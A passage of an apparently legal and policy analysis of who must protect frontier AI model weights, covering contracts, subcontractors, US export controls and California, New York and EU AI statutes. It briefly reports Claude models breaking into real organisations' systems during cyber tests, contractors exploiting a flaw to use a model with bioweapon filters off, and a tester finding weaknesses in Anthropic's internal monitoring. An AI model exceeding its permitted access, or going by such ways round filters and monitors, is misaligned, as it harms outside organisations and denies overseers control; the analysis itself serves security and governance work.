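In May 2025, an OpenAI representative accompanied by armed security delivered the weights of the company's o3 model in locked metal briefcases (Keating, 2026, *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, quoted by van der Weij on LessWrong). Scientists first used the model for many kinds of research. By late August, it was running on a classified network (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

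Researchers can use the model without access to its weights. Only a much smaller group, those who administer Venado or can enter the room where it stands, can copy them. Anyone working on a classified network needs a security clearance, and few companies could match the laboratory's guards. But the network's isolation also keeps OpenAI out, and it is not publicly known whether the company kept an encryption key.

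The armed escort protected the weights only during the journey, and the copy may stay at the laboratory for years. The US government owns the laboratory, but a company called Triad National Security runs it under contract, so most of the people closest to the weights work for a contractor. If one of them leaked the weights, OpenAI would need to know whether Triad, the government or both had promised to protect the files. OpenAI's agreement presumably covers this, but the terms are not public. The federal trade secret statute might not help against the government, because it gives no right to sue over a government body's "otherwise lawful activity".

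### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would give Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, to a limited number of companies for testing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had started using it on the day of the announcement. According to Fortune (2026), one of them worked for a contractor to Anthropic, and the group had guessed the model's location from information that other hackers had taken from the data supplier Mercor. The group had not used Mythos for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments".

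Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes what is probably the same incident, though the company does not appear to have said so. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* summarises that account. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors, which pay people to write and rate examples for training, exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a password that lets software use a model, and used models outside their assigned work. They could access Mythos Preview for about two weeks without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons. An outside tip alerted Anthropic, which contained the problem within 90 minutes.

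Nobody took any model weights. The access ran through the vendors' environment and reached no customer data, as ai.rud.is notes. Anthropic could therefore end the misuse by closing off access, which Meta could not do with LLaMA. But ending it quickly depended on someone telling Anthropic, and the group kept whatever it learned from the model during those two weeks.

The contractors almost certainly broke their terms of work. They are also more exposed under American computer-crime law than the vendor's employee in the standing example, who had full permission to open the files. Using a flaw to obtain a key looks much more like getting past a technical barrier than misusing a login they were given. The other people in the forum may have had no contract with Anthropic or its vendors, so computer-crime law would matter more in a claim against them.

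### The breach at Mercor

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that Mercor had confirmed a security breach. The article listed Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among Mercor's customers. The attackers got in through malicious code that someone had planted in a version of LiteLLM, a free software library that many companies use to connect their programs to AI models.

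The most sensitive material for developers may have been their training methods. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) cites a Wired report that the attackers might have obtained them, and says that OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. None of the reports lists model weights among the stolen material, and a company that supplies training data would not normally need the weights.

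Meta suspended its work with Mercor, which it could do without going to court. The lawsuits came from the people whose personal details had leaked. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) reports at least seven class actions, with complaints about stolen biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. Some of the suits also concern how Mercor collected and shared data. Mercor says it strongly disputes the claims, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

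A developer whose methods leaked in this way would find it harder to prove a loss than a worker whose identity documents leaked. The developer would have to show which methods the attackers took and that a competitor gained from them. With stolen weights, it could at least identify the file that was taken. Still, the Mercor breach seems to have had one consequence a developer could point to, as it reportedly helped the forum group find Mythos. A data supplier's contract should therefore cover details such as account names and model locations, even though they have little value on their own.

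Contractors' staff also move between competitors that serve the same developers. Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the data-labelling company Scale AI sued Mercor and a former Scale executive, Eugene Ling. Scale alleged that Ling had taken more than 100 confidential documents to Mercor, including strategies about a large customer. The suit concerns Scale's own secrets, but documents about a customer may also contain what that customer said in confidence. The customer may not learn of the loss unless its contract requires the contractor to report it.

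### Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic

Outsiders also include suppliers of ordinary office software. In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems in under twelve hours. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, explains that the agents got in through other companies' software for sales, human resources and IT. By Cathedral's account, they reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages in which staff discussed Anthropic's advanced models.

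Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of business systems, but said no model weights, source code or customer conversations were affected. Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic aprovechando fallos* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic blocked the access the same day and found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws.

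The incident is therefore little evidence of how well Anthropic guards its weights. It does show that attackers can get information from suppliers who have never held a model and use it to help steal one later. Staff messages might reveal who approves access to the weights or which systems hold them. Suppliers of office software usually sell on standard terms with low liability caps, and may not know that their product could help someone steal a frontier model.

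Chowdhary reports that the test ran under Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure programme, which invites outsiders to look for flaws and report them. Anthropic complained that Cathedral had not disclosed all of its testing, while Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. The disagreement could matter legally, because such programmes normally permit only testing that follows their rules. A researcher who goes further may lose the programme's protection and become an intruder. Anthropic also could not by itself authorise anyone to break into the software suppliers' systems, because the suppliers are separate companies.

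### What testers learn

Outside testers are useful partly because they are independent, so a developer cannot simply forbid them to discuss what they find. The evaluator METR received non-public material from Anthropic to review part of the company's February 2026 risk report. METR's public *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* nonetheless found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. A confidentiality clause that let the developer block such a finding would make the review nearly worthless. A better clause would let the developer remove particular secrets but still let the tester publish its judgment.

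Some of what testers learn would help a thief. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring system in early 2026 and found several new weaknesses, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic had patched only some of them by August. Someone who stole that employee's notes might learn how to act inside the company without setting off an alarm. Testers should perhaps protect such findings almost as carefully as a copy of the model, at least until the developer fixes the flaws.

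A tester that only has access to a model may also have to keep it contained. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The models were working in an environment belonging to Irregular, a firm that tests them for hacking skills. Anthropic had switched off their cyber safeguards for the tests, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the models' internet access to a misconfiguration in that environment. The incidents did not concern theft of the models' weights, but a contract that covers only secrecy would not settle which company had to check the connection.

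### Suing a subcontractor

Suppose the vendor in the running example passed its copy of the weights to a smaller firm, which left the files on an unprotected server where a stranger found them. The developer has a contract with the vendor and none with the firm. It can sue the vendor if the vendor promised to keep the weights secret, but the vendor may be insolvent, or its contract may cap its liability at a low amount.

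A direct claim in contract is difficult because, as a rule, only the parties to a contract can enforce it. American courts make an exception for an outsider whom the parties intended to benefit. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, gives the example of a builder who orders timber for a customer's house. The customer benefits from the timber merchant's promise only incidentally, so cannot enforce it. In 2019, California's Supreme Court held that an employee could not enforce her employer's contract with a payroll company because helping employees was not a motivating purpose of the contract. A developer would have a better argument if the subcontract stated that its security terms were meant to protect the developer's weights.

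English law is clearer. Under the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, a third party can enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it, or if the term purports to benefit the third party and nothing shows that the parties intended otherwise. The contract must identify the third party by name or description. Many commercial contracts contain a standard clause excluding the Act, so a developer should check the subcontract for one before relying on the Act.

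Trade secret law applies to some subcontractors even without a contract. A subcontractor that knows the weights came to it through a vendor with a duty of secrecy is liable to the developer for using or disclosing them without consent. Holding the subcontractor liable for leaving a server open is much harder, because carelessness is not obviously use or disclosure. In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), the English High Court struck out a breach of confidence claim against a retailer whose systems hackers had entered. The judge held that the claim required misuse by the retailer itself, and that failing to keep hackers out was not enough.

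A negligence claim covers carelessness but usually fails for purely financial loss. In *Junior Books v Veitchi* (1983), the House of Lords let a factory owner sue a flooring subcontractor directly over a defective floor, but later judges have confined that decision almost to its facts. In *Simaan v Pilkington* (1988), the Court of Appeal refused a building contractor's claim against a glass supplier with whom it had no contract. The companies had arranged their relations through a chain of contracts, and the court saw no reason to let the contractor bypass it. A developer that chose to contract only with its vendor would probably fail in a similar claim against the vendor's subcontractor. The developer could rely on sub-bailment if a file counted as goods, but English law does not treat files as goods and American courts are unlikely to.

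### What flow-down clauses add

A flow-down clause requires a contractor to put certain terms of its own contract into its subcontracts. EU data protection law requires a company that processes personal data for another to impose the same obligations on any further processor, and the company remains fully liable if that processor fails to meet them. The US Defense Department requires contractors to pass cybersecurity and incident-reporting terms to subcontractors that handle sensitive defence information.

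AI licences also use the technique. Llama 2's licence requires anyone who passes on the weights, or a model derived from them, to include a copy of the licence. Mistral built Miqu from Llama 2, so this requirement probably applied when Mistral supplied Miqu to customers. Recipients could learn from the licence what Meta allowed, but the clause was useless as a security measure because Llama 2's weights were already public.

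For closed weights, a flow-down clause can hold a vendor's smaller subcontractor to the same security terms as the vendor. It also strengthens the developer's trade secret claim, because the developer can show a written promise of confidentiality from each firm in the chain, which the owner in *Turret Labs v. CargoSprint* could not.

An ordinary flow-down clause gives the vendor, but not the developer, the right to sue a subcontractor, so a developer relying on that clause has to claim from the vendor. Suppose the vendor's liability to the developer is capped at $50 million and the subcontractor's liability to the vendor at $2 million. If a leak by the subcontractor costs the developer $1 billion, the developer can claim at most $50 million from the vendor, which can recover at most $2 million from the subcontractor. If the vendor has only $10 million, the developer must share that and any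 money from the subcontractor with the vendor's other creditors.

The developer can avoid the last problem by having the firm sign a short confidentiality agreement with the developer before receiving the weights. The developer can then ask a court for an urgent order against the firm without waiting for the vendor to act. It should also negotiate the cap in that agreement, because the $2 million limit would normally apply if it relied instead on a right to enforce the vendor's subcontract.

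Some software suppliers will not accept any terms. LiteLLM's main code has a standard open-source licence that disclaims all liability, so Mercor could not have bound the library's authors to its customers' security terms just by using it. A developer can instead make the contractor responsible for all the software it chooses to use, whoever wrote it.

A contract clause also does not show that anyone is following it. Until April 2026, about 50,000 people at Anthropic's data vendors could use its models without the bioweapon filters, and only the vendors had vetted them. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that someone seeking a bioweapon could probably have got a job at one of those vendors. No weights were exposed. But a developer takes the same risk if it relies on vendors to vet people who have a copy of the weights and never checks the results,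 and it cannot switch off that copy.

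## Export control: when access counts as transfer

A developer that sends weights to a foreign vendor may need a government licence as well as a contract. Export controls apply to anyone who sends a controlled item abroad or reveals it to a foreigner, whether or not they own it, so they can bind hosts and contractors even if they have made no promises to the developer. In January 2025 the United States added the weights of the most advanced closed models to its list of controlled items. It never enforced that control, and in November 2026 it removed weights from the list in a rule that mostly concerns access to chips.

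### Export, release and access information

The main American export controls are the Export Administration Regulations, administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). They cover almost everything in the United States, and American products wherever they are. Most of these items need no licence for most destinations. Commerce lists the sensitive ones and labels the rest "EAR99".

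Four definitions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* matter most for weights:

- An export is sending or taking an item out of the United States "in any manner", including over a network. A company that sends a file to its own foreign office has exported it.
- A release happens when a foreign person inspects something that reveals technology or source code to them, or when someone tells or writes it to them.
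- A deemed export is a release of technology or source code inside the United States. The law treats it as an export to the foreign person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.
- Access information is a key, password or network code that lets someone read encrypted technology or software. As with the decryption keys discussed earlier, handing it over can need the same permission as handing over the contents.

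"Access information" is the newest of these terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) added it while bringing its definitions closer to those in the defence trade rules.

Once an item is abroad, sending it from one foreign country to another is a reexport. Changing who uses it, or for what, within one foreign country is an in-country transfer, even if the item does not move.

The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not object code, the form of a program that a machine runs, and weights do not fit neatly into these categories. They resemble object code because nobody writes them by hand or learns much by reading them. The Commerce Department classified them as technology in January 2025, but that classification ended with the rule that created it. If weights are object code, an American developer can let a foreign employee in San Francisco open them without exporting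 anything. This argument does not help someone who sends a decryption key abroad, because the provision on access information also covers object code.

### Four ways to share a model

The table shows how the definitions apply to four common acts. It does not show whether an act needs a licence, which depends on the item, the destination and the recipient.

| Act | Is it an export, or something similar? | Who is responsible |
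|---|---|---|
| Storing weights in a foreign data centre | Yes, unless the sender encrypts them to the required standard | The developer that sends them |
| Giving a foreign engineer a login | Yes, if weights are technology and the engineer opens them | Usually the company that gives the login |
| Serving a model through an interface | No, as far as the weights are concerned | Nobody |
| Renting chips to a foreign firm | Not by itself, but it can now change the chips' end use | The data centre's owner or operator, or another party making the transfer |

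The answer on foreign storage relies on Commerce Department guidance about cloud computing. In January 2009 Commerce issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity is not subject to the regulations, and it took the same position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Commerce reasoned in the 2009 opinion that a host supplies a service rather than shipping anything, so the customer is the exporter of whatever it sends through that service. A developer that uploads its weights to a rented data centre in Ireland is therefore the exporter, rather than the Irish host.

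This reasoning is less convincing if the host moves the weights on its own initiative. Suppose the Irish site runs short of space and the host copies the files to Singapore without asking. The developer did not choose that destination and may not know about it, so the host seems to be the reexporter. A developer can reduce the uncertainty by listing the permitted countries in its contract.

The engineer's case depends on immigration status as well as nationality. The University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* explains that the rule does not apply to lawful permanent residents of the United States or to certain protected people, such as refugees. For everyone else, only the most recent citizenship or permanent residency matters, so an engineer born in China who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The login alone is probably not a release, because the definition requires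 an inspection that reveals something. But a developer that gives someone a login to controlled weights can hardly claim it didn't expect them to open the files.

If the engineer works for the host, the developer may not know the engineer exists. In a 2011 opinion, Commerce concluded that a cloud host makes no deemed export when foreign administrators who maintain its systems come across a customer's technology, because the host is not the exporter. On that reasoning, the technician's employer in the standing example would not breach the deemed-export rule by hiring him, even if he were a foreign citizen. But the opinion predates the current definitions, under which "any act causing the 'release'" of technology needs permission, so a host that knowingly gave a foreign technician a login to readable weights would be unwise to rely on it.

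The simplest case is serving a model to foreign users, who never receive the weights. Commerce has long held that a company does not export software by running it on an American server for people abroad, provided that they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. If the model's answer contained unpublished technology on Commerce's list, such as a method for making a controlled material, the developer would risk exporting that technology, but not the weights.

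Until November 2026, the 2009 opinion also allowed data centres to rent advanced chips to companies that were not allowed to buy them. Customers abroad could train a model on those chips and download it. This left a large gap in export controls on computing power, and the government tried two very different approaches to the gap and the resulting models.

### The January 2025 control on weights

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule set worldwide limits on advanced chips and added entry 4E091 to the control list for what the Bureau of Industry and Security called "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". "Dual-use" items have both civilian and military uses. The entry covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations (additions and multiplications). At typical efficiency, 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about three months to perform that many.

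A training threshold is easy to apply because the developer knows how much computing it bought, but it is only a rough measure of danger. Better methods can produce an equally capable model with less computing, and the control would not have covered that model.

The entry did not cover open weights. The regulations generally exclude "published" technology, which includes technology posted on a public website without restrictions on further distribution. This was odd from a security standpoint, because a developer could release a model to the whole world without a licence but might need one to send the same files to a single well-guarded data centre. The exemption is still defensible, because a licence rule cannot do much about files that are already public.

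The definition of "published" also leaves some doubt about leaks, because it does not specify who must have made the technology public or with whose permission. If the vendor's employee posts closed weights online, people who download them later could argue that the weights are now published and no longer controlled. Commerce could reply that the developer had never lifted its restrictions. The employee would be in a weaker position than the downloaders, because making controlled weights available to the world is a way of sending them abroad.

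A special provision extended the control to models trained outside the United States if their weights were above the threshold and the data centre that produced them relied on listed chips or computers subject to American export controls. The provision applied wherever the weights were sent and covered weights that someone had retrained or compressed, so a vendor in Paris could not avoid the rule by adapting a controlled model.

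The rule aimed to keep advanced models away from malicious actors while giving access to "secure and responsible" foreign organisations, as Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025) put it. A licence exception allowed companies headquartered in the United States or one of eighteen close allies, including Britain and Japan, to receive controlled weights without an individual licence, as long as they kept the weights out of countries under an American arms embargo. The rule's security conditions for foreign data centres drew partly on FedRAMP High, the standard that American agencies use for cloud services holding their most sensitive unclassified data.

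Data-centre companies could also apply for broader authorisations. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* describes two. One would have let an approved company from a listed country build sites around the world. The other covered approved companies in particular countries, subject to limits on their total computing power. A company that wanted the commercial benefit of either authorisation therefore had a strong reason to meet the security standard, whether or not the owner of any weights had asked for it.

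For hosts inside the United States, Commerce added a warning instead of a licence condition. The warning, "red flag 28", concerned an American cloud company that trains an advanced model for the US subsidiary of a foreign firm and then hands over the weights (Faegre Drinker, 2025). The handover takes place in the United States, but the weights may soon leave the country. Commerce was asking the host to consider where the weights would go next, even though the host had trained the model for a customer.

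These conditions were the closest thing in American export law to a security standard for custodians of weights. But they applied to organisations that wanted permission to hold weights abroad, not to developers or hosts that kept identical weights in the United States.

### From non-enforcement to removal

The rule took effect in January 2025, but companies did not have to comply with its licence requirements until 15 May, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, so in practice no developer had to obtain a licence for its weights under entry 4E091.

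The announcement did not delete the text, because only a further rule can do that. The official version of the regulations dated 17 August 2026 still contained the provision on foreign-trained weights, fifteen months after the announcement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the uncertainty this caused, because the Diffusion Rule had also restated some earlier guidance and nobody knew how much of that guidance still applied. A developer that sent weights to a foreign host during those months relied on a policy of non-enforcement that the government could have changed.

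The uncertainty ended on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule. This included entry 4E091, the control on model weights, which was not replaced. The document kept some provisions on chips, such as the worldwide reach of American control over advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

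### The new rule on access to chips

The rule that removed entry 4E091 also created section 744.24, which is meant to stop companies from renting what they are not allowed to buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that existing restrictions would have little effect if companies could get around them by using data centres in other countries. "Super intelligence" here means artificial intelligence, because an executive order had changed the government's term.

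Under section 744.24, a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the site will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the customers' ultimate parents are headquartered there. Commerce decides applications case by case. The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media.

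"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 chip can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,832, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s. Data centres that share work across a network count as one, so a host cannot avoid the rule just by dividing a customer's chips between two buildings.

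The exporter must have "knowledge" of the prohibited use, which in these regulations includes awareness of a high probability of it. The government can infer that awareness from a company's deliberate failure to look. Chip sellers and data centres also have to investigate their customers' ownership. A seller that finds that a Malaysian customer has a Chinese parent company can't ignore it, but one that investigated properly and was deceived has a reasonable defence under this section.

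The rule also applies to chips already abroad. If a data centre starts providing significant computing power to a restricted company after the chips arrive, "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer" must obtain a licence. Commerce treats the new customer's remote access as a change in the chips' end use, and so as an in-country transfer, even if no chip moves. This is a considerable change from the 2009 opinion.

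The quoted phrase leaves some doubt about who must apply when several companies control a site. In the Anthropic arrangements described earlier, one company financed the chips, another owned the building and a third ran the data centre. If a similar site abroad accepted a restricted customer, the operator would know first and be the natural applicant. A financing vehicle that owns the chips might never see the customer list, but it is still an owner in the ordinary sense. Its lawyers would probably want the operator to promise not to accept such customers and to report any it did accept.

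Data centres that were already serving restricted companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier arrangements are contestable, and public comments remain open until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

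Section 744.24 does not protect weights in a host's custody. A data centre in Norway could hold a copy of an American frontier model and rent chips in the next room to a Chinese company. If the Chinese company stayed below the threshold, the host would need no licence under this section. If it exceeded the threshold, the host would have to seek a licence for the rental, but the section still would not require it to separate the weights more securely from the rented chips.

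The threshold is also far too high to stop someone from using stolen weights. The model in the standing example needs only about 25 H100s, so a restricted company could rent enough to run 30 stolen copies and stay just below the limit. The rule is mainly meant to limit the much larger amount of computing needed to train an advanced model, so this is not really a fault. But a developer should not rely on the rule to make stolen weights useless.

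The section may still affect some model services, because it covers both direct and indirect provision of computing power "to or for" a restricted company. A developer that served enough requests from a Chinese company to occupy more than 758 H100s abroad might be providing computing power for it, even if the company saw only the model's answers. It is unclear whether Commerce would read the section that way. Such a reading would treat ordinary access to a model as access to the chips that run it, but would leave the weights uncontrolled.

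### What still applies to closed weights

With entry 4E091 gone, the weights of an American closed model are probably EAR99, unless another entry covers them. If the weights count as technology or software, the regulations still apply, and a developer needs a licence, for example, to send them to Iran or North Korea, to a company on one of Commerce's lists of restricted parties, or to someone who will use them for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Work at advanced chip factories in China is also restricted. A model built for a weapon could instead fall under the State Department's stricter defence trade rules.

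These restrictions leave a great deal uncontrolled. An American developer could apparently send frontier weights to an unlisted Chinese company for ordinary civilian use without a licence, but would need one to send the same company a single advanced chip. This division is strange if the concern is what the company can do with AI, because a chip is only useful for building or running a model, while the weights are the finished product of billions of dollars' worth of chips. The main argument for the division is that chips are easier to control. Few factories can make them and customs officers can inspect shipments, whereas a file can leave the country in half an hour without anybody noticing.

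American developers have strong commercial reasons not to give their weights away, so the lack of a licence requirement may make little difference to deliberate transfers. It matters more when a company is careless about where its copies go. For example, a vendor that moved closed weights to an office in an ordinary destination might break its contract but not export law.

Commerce could restore a control fairly quickly, because the regulations let it list an item temporarily while it decides on a permanent classification. In 2020 it used this power for software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images. It could presumably do the same for weights if a particular model worried officials enough.

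The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department firmer authority over remote access by adding it to the acts that the department can control under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but it does not appear to have become law. Its sponsors were mainly concerned with chips, but its remote access provision could also apply to models if Commerce listed their weights as controlled items again. Serving a model to some customers through an interface might then require a licence.

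In June, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a narrower bill, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to Commerce (IANS, *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole*, 2026). Its sponsors still described rented chips as a gap in export controls. Section 744.24 has since closed part of that gap without new legislation, but a statute would be harder to undo, since a later administration could repeal the section as easily as this one repealed the control on weights.

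### Whether this is a duty to keep weights safe

Export controls give companies a reason to take security seriously. The government can impose a civil penalty for an unlicensed export without proving fault, and a wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison. If closed weights were on the list, a developer that let staff copy them freely would soon be at risk of breaking the law. It would want to know who had logins, their nationalities, and which countries its hosts used.

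But a ban on transfers leaves out much of what a security duty would cover. In the United States, one American can hand technology to another without exporting it. If the technician in the standing example is an American citizen who keeps the drive in a drawer at home, neither he nor the host has exported anything, even though the developer has lost control of a copy. The host could also leave the files on an unprotected server in Ohio for a year without breaking an export rule, as long as no foreigner received them.

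If a foreign hacker took the weights from that server, it would be less clear whether the host had exported them. The weights would leave the country, but the hacker would have sent them. The regulations mostly refer to acts such as sending, taking and releasing, and failing to lock a server is not naturally any of these. The government could argue that a host which knew about the security flaw had caused the release. That argument would be much harder to make against a host that was merely careless.

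The duty is also owed to the government, not to the developer. A host that breaks the rules pays its penalty to the Treasury, and export law gives the developer no claim for the billions it may have lost. In some cases the developer can itself face a penalty because, under the cloud guidance, it is the exporter of weights it sends to a foreign host.

Export rules come much closer to a security duty when permission depends on taking precautions. Under Commerce's January 2026 rule on selling certain chips to China, for example, the buyer must use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026). The law firm Pillsbury also lists the physical security of the chips among the requirements. A buyer that ignored these conditions would break the terms on which it received the chips, even if no intruder got in.

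The regulations also let a company outside the United States show controlled technology it holds to employees from third countries without a further licence, if it meets certain conditions. One way to qualify is to screen those employees for substantive contacts with countries under an arms embargo, have them sign confidentiality agreements, maintain a security plan and keep the records for at least five years. A foreign host holding controlled weights could therefore have ended up doing most of what a sensible developer would require in a contract.

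An older provision on encryption software goes further. A company that makes certain encryption programs available online, where people abroad can reach them, has exported them unless it "takes precautions adequate to prevent unauthorized transfer". The regulations describe suitable precautions, such as checking the internet addresses of systems that request a copy and making recipients acknowledge the export rules. Under this provision, a company can violate export controls by failing to protect a file, even if it never meant to send the file to anyone.

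Commerce could write a similar provision for frontier weights, but it would first have to put them back on the control list. The provision would treat a custodian that left weights exposed to foreign downloads as having exported them, unless the custodian had taken adequate precautions. It could apply equally to developers, hosts and vendors. The checks written for encryption software would be far too weak, since any competent thief can disguise an internet address. The provision would not cover an American who stole weights for use in the United States.

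## Which parties security statutes name

Export rules apply to anyone who sends or reveals a controlled item. The newer AI safety statutes in California, New York and the European Union instead require the company that trained a model, or markets it under its own name, to protect it. None of them makes a host responsible for the weights it stores.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Article 55 of the EU AI Act |
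|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | A "large frontier developer", which has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue over $500 million in the previous year | The same | The "provider" of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", which the EU presumes above 10^25 operations |
| Security duty | Publish and follow a plan that covers the security of unreleased weights | The same, described "in detail" | Ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure |
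| When to report a theft of weights | Within 15 days, but only if it causes death or bodily injury | Within 72 hours, on the same condition | Without undue delay if it is a serious incident; within five days under the Code of Practice |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
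| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |

### California and New York

California's SB 53 mainly requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety plan. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the plan must describe "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against insiders and outsiders. The Act sets no minimum level of security. But a developer breaks the law if it does not follow its own plan, or if it makes a materially misleading statement about following it, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith.

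A voluntary promise therefore becomes enforceable in California once a developer puts it in this plan. That gives the developer a reason to keep the promise, but also to make it vaguer, because the state's attorney general can enforce only what the developer wrote. If a plan excluded "sophisticated insiders", as Anthropic's policy does, the attorney general would have to decide who counts as an insider, which is the question Habryka raised.

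The Act does not define "unreleased". The word makes more sense if it refers to weights that the developer has not published, which would cover a closed model for as long as it stays closed. If it referred to models not yet on sale, the duty would end at launch, just when the developer starts to make many more copies.

The reporting duty is narrow because a theft of weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The developer need not report a copy in a technician's drawer, or files that a vendor's employee posted, until somebody gets hurt, and by then the state can do little about the leak. A shorter 24-hour deadline applies if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. That deadline does not cover a theft that has not yet hurt anyone, because the theft is not yet a critical safety incident.

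New York's legislature first passed a broader test. The original bill, as published by the New York State Senate, made theft or accidental release of weights, or unauthorised access to them, reportable if it provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That would probably have covered the posted files and might have covered the technician's copy. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the bill in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026. The amendment adopted California's test.

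Under both laws, a frontier developer is someone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. This excludes a company that only stores or runs such a model, and probably also a vendor that uses modest computing power to adapt somebody else's. Some hosts also train frontier models, but their plans have to cover only their own models. SpaceX, which owns xAI, would have to describe how it protects the weights of xAI's Grok, but not those of the Anthropic models in its data centres.

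A host's location can still bring a developer under the New York Act. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the Act covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, while California's law has no such express limit. A Californian developer that rented a data centre in Buffalo would therefore be subject to New York's rules, but its host would not.

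The amended text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) mentions parties other than the developer in only a few places. It preserves a developer's right to argue that another person was responsible for the harm from an incident, which could help a developer whose host was careless. But it does not require that person to secure anything, and it creates no private right to sue. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes. The statement names the developer's main shareholders and contacts but does not have to list the companies that hold copies of the weights, although that list would be more useful to an official trying to trace a leak.

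SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal body, so a contract like the one that put OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos could override parts of the law.

### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

The European duty is broader. *Article 55*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires a provider to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for its model and for "the physical infrastructure of the model". The European Commission's *Recital 115*, an explanatory passage in the same Act, mentions weights, servers and physical access controls, and covers accidental leaks as well as theft. The recital qualifies the duty with "if appropriate", which may allow a developer that rents its machines to argue for a narrower duty.

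A provider is a company that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. Storing the files does not make a host a provider. A vendor that retrains the model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For retraining, the Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

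Most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. A provider that has not signed must show by other adequate means that it complies. The people who led drafting of the Code's security chapter assumed the systemic-risk rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could soon pass the 10^25 threshold, which the Commission is now reviewing.

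Each signatory chooses a "Security Goal", meaning a list of the attackers its protections should stop. The list must include insiders and non-state outsiders. To meet the goal, the signatory should take measures such as these:

- Keep a secure register of every device and location that stores the weights.
- Encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypt them only into temporary memory.
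- Use confidential computing "as appropriate".
- Restrict entry to data centres to the staff who need it, with regular inspections for unauthorised people or devices.
- Check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who might be able to read or alter the weights.

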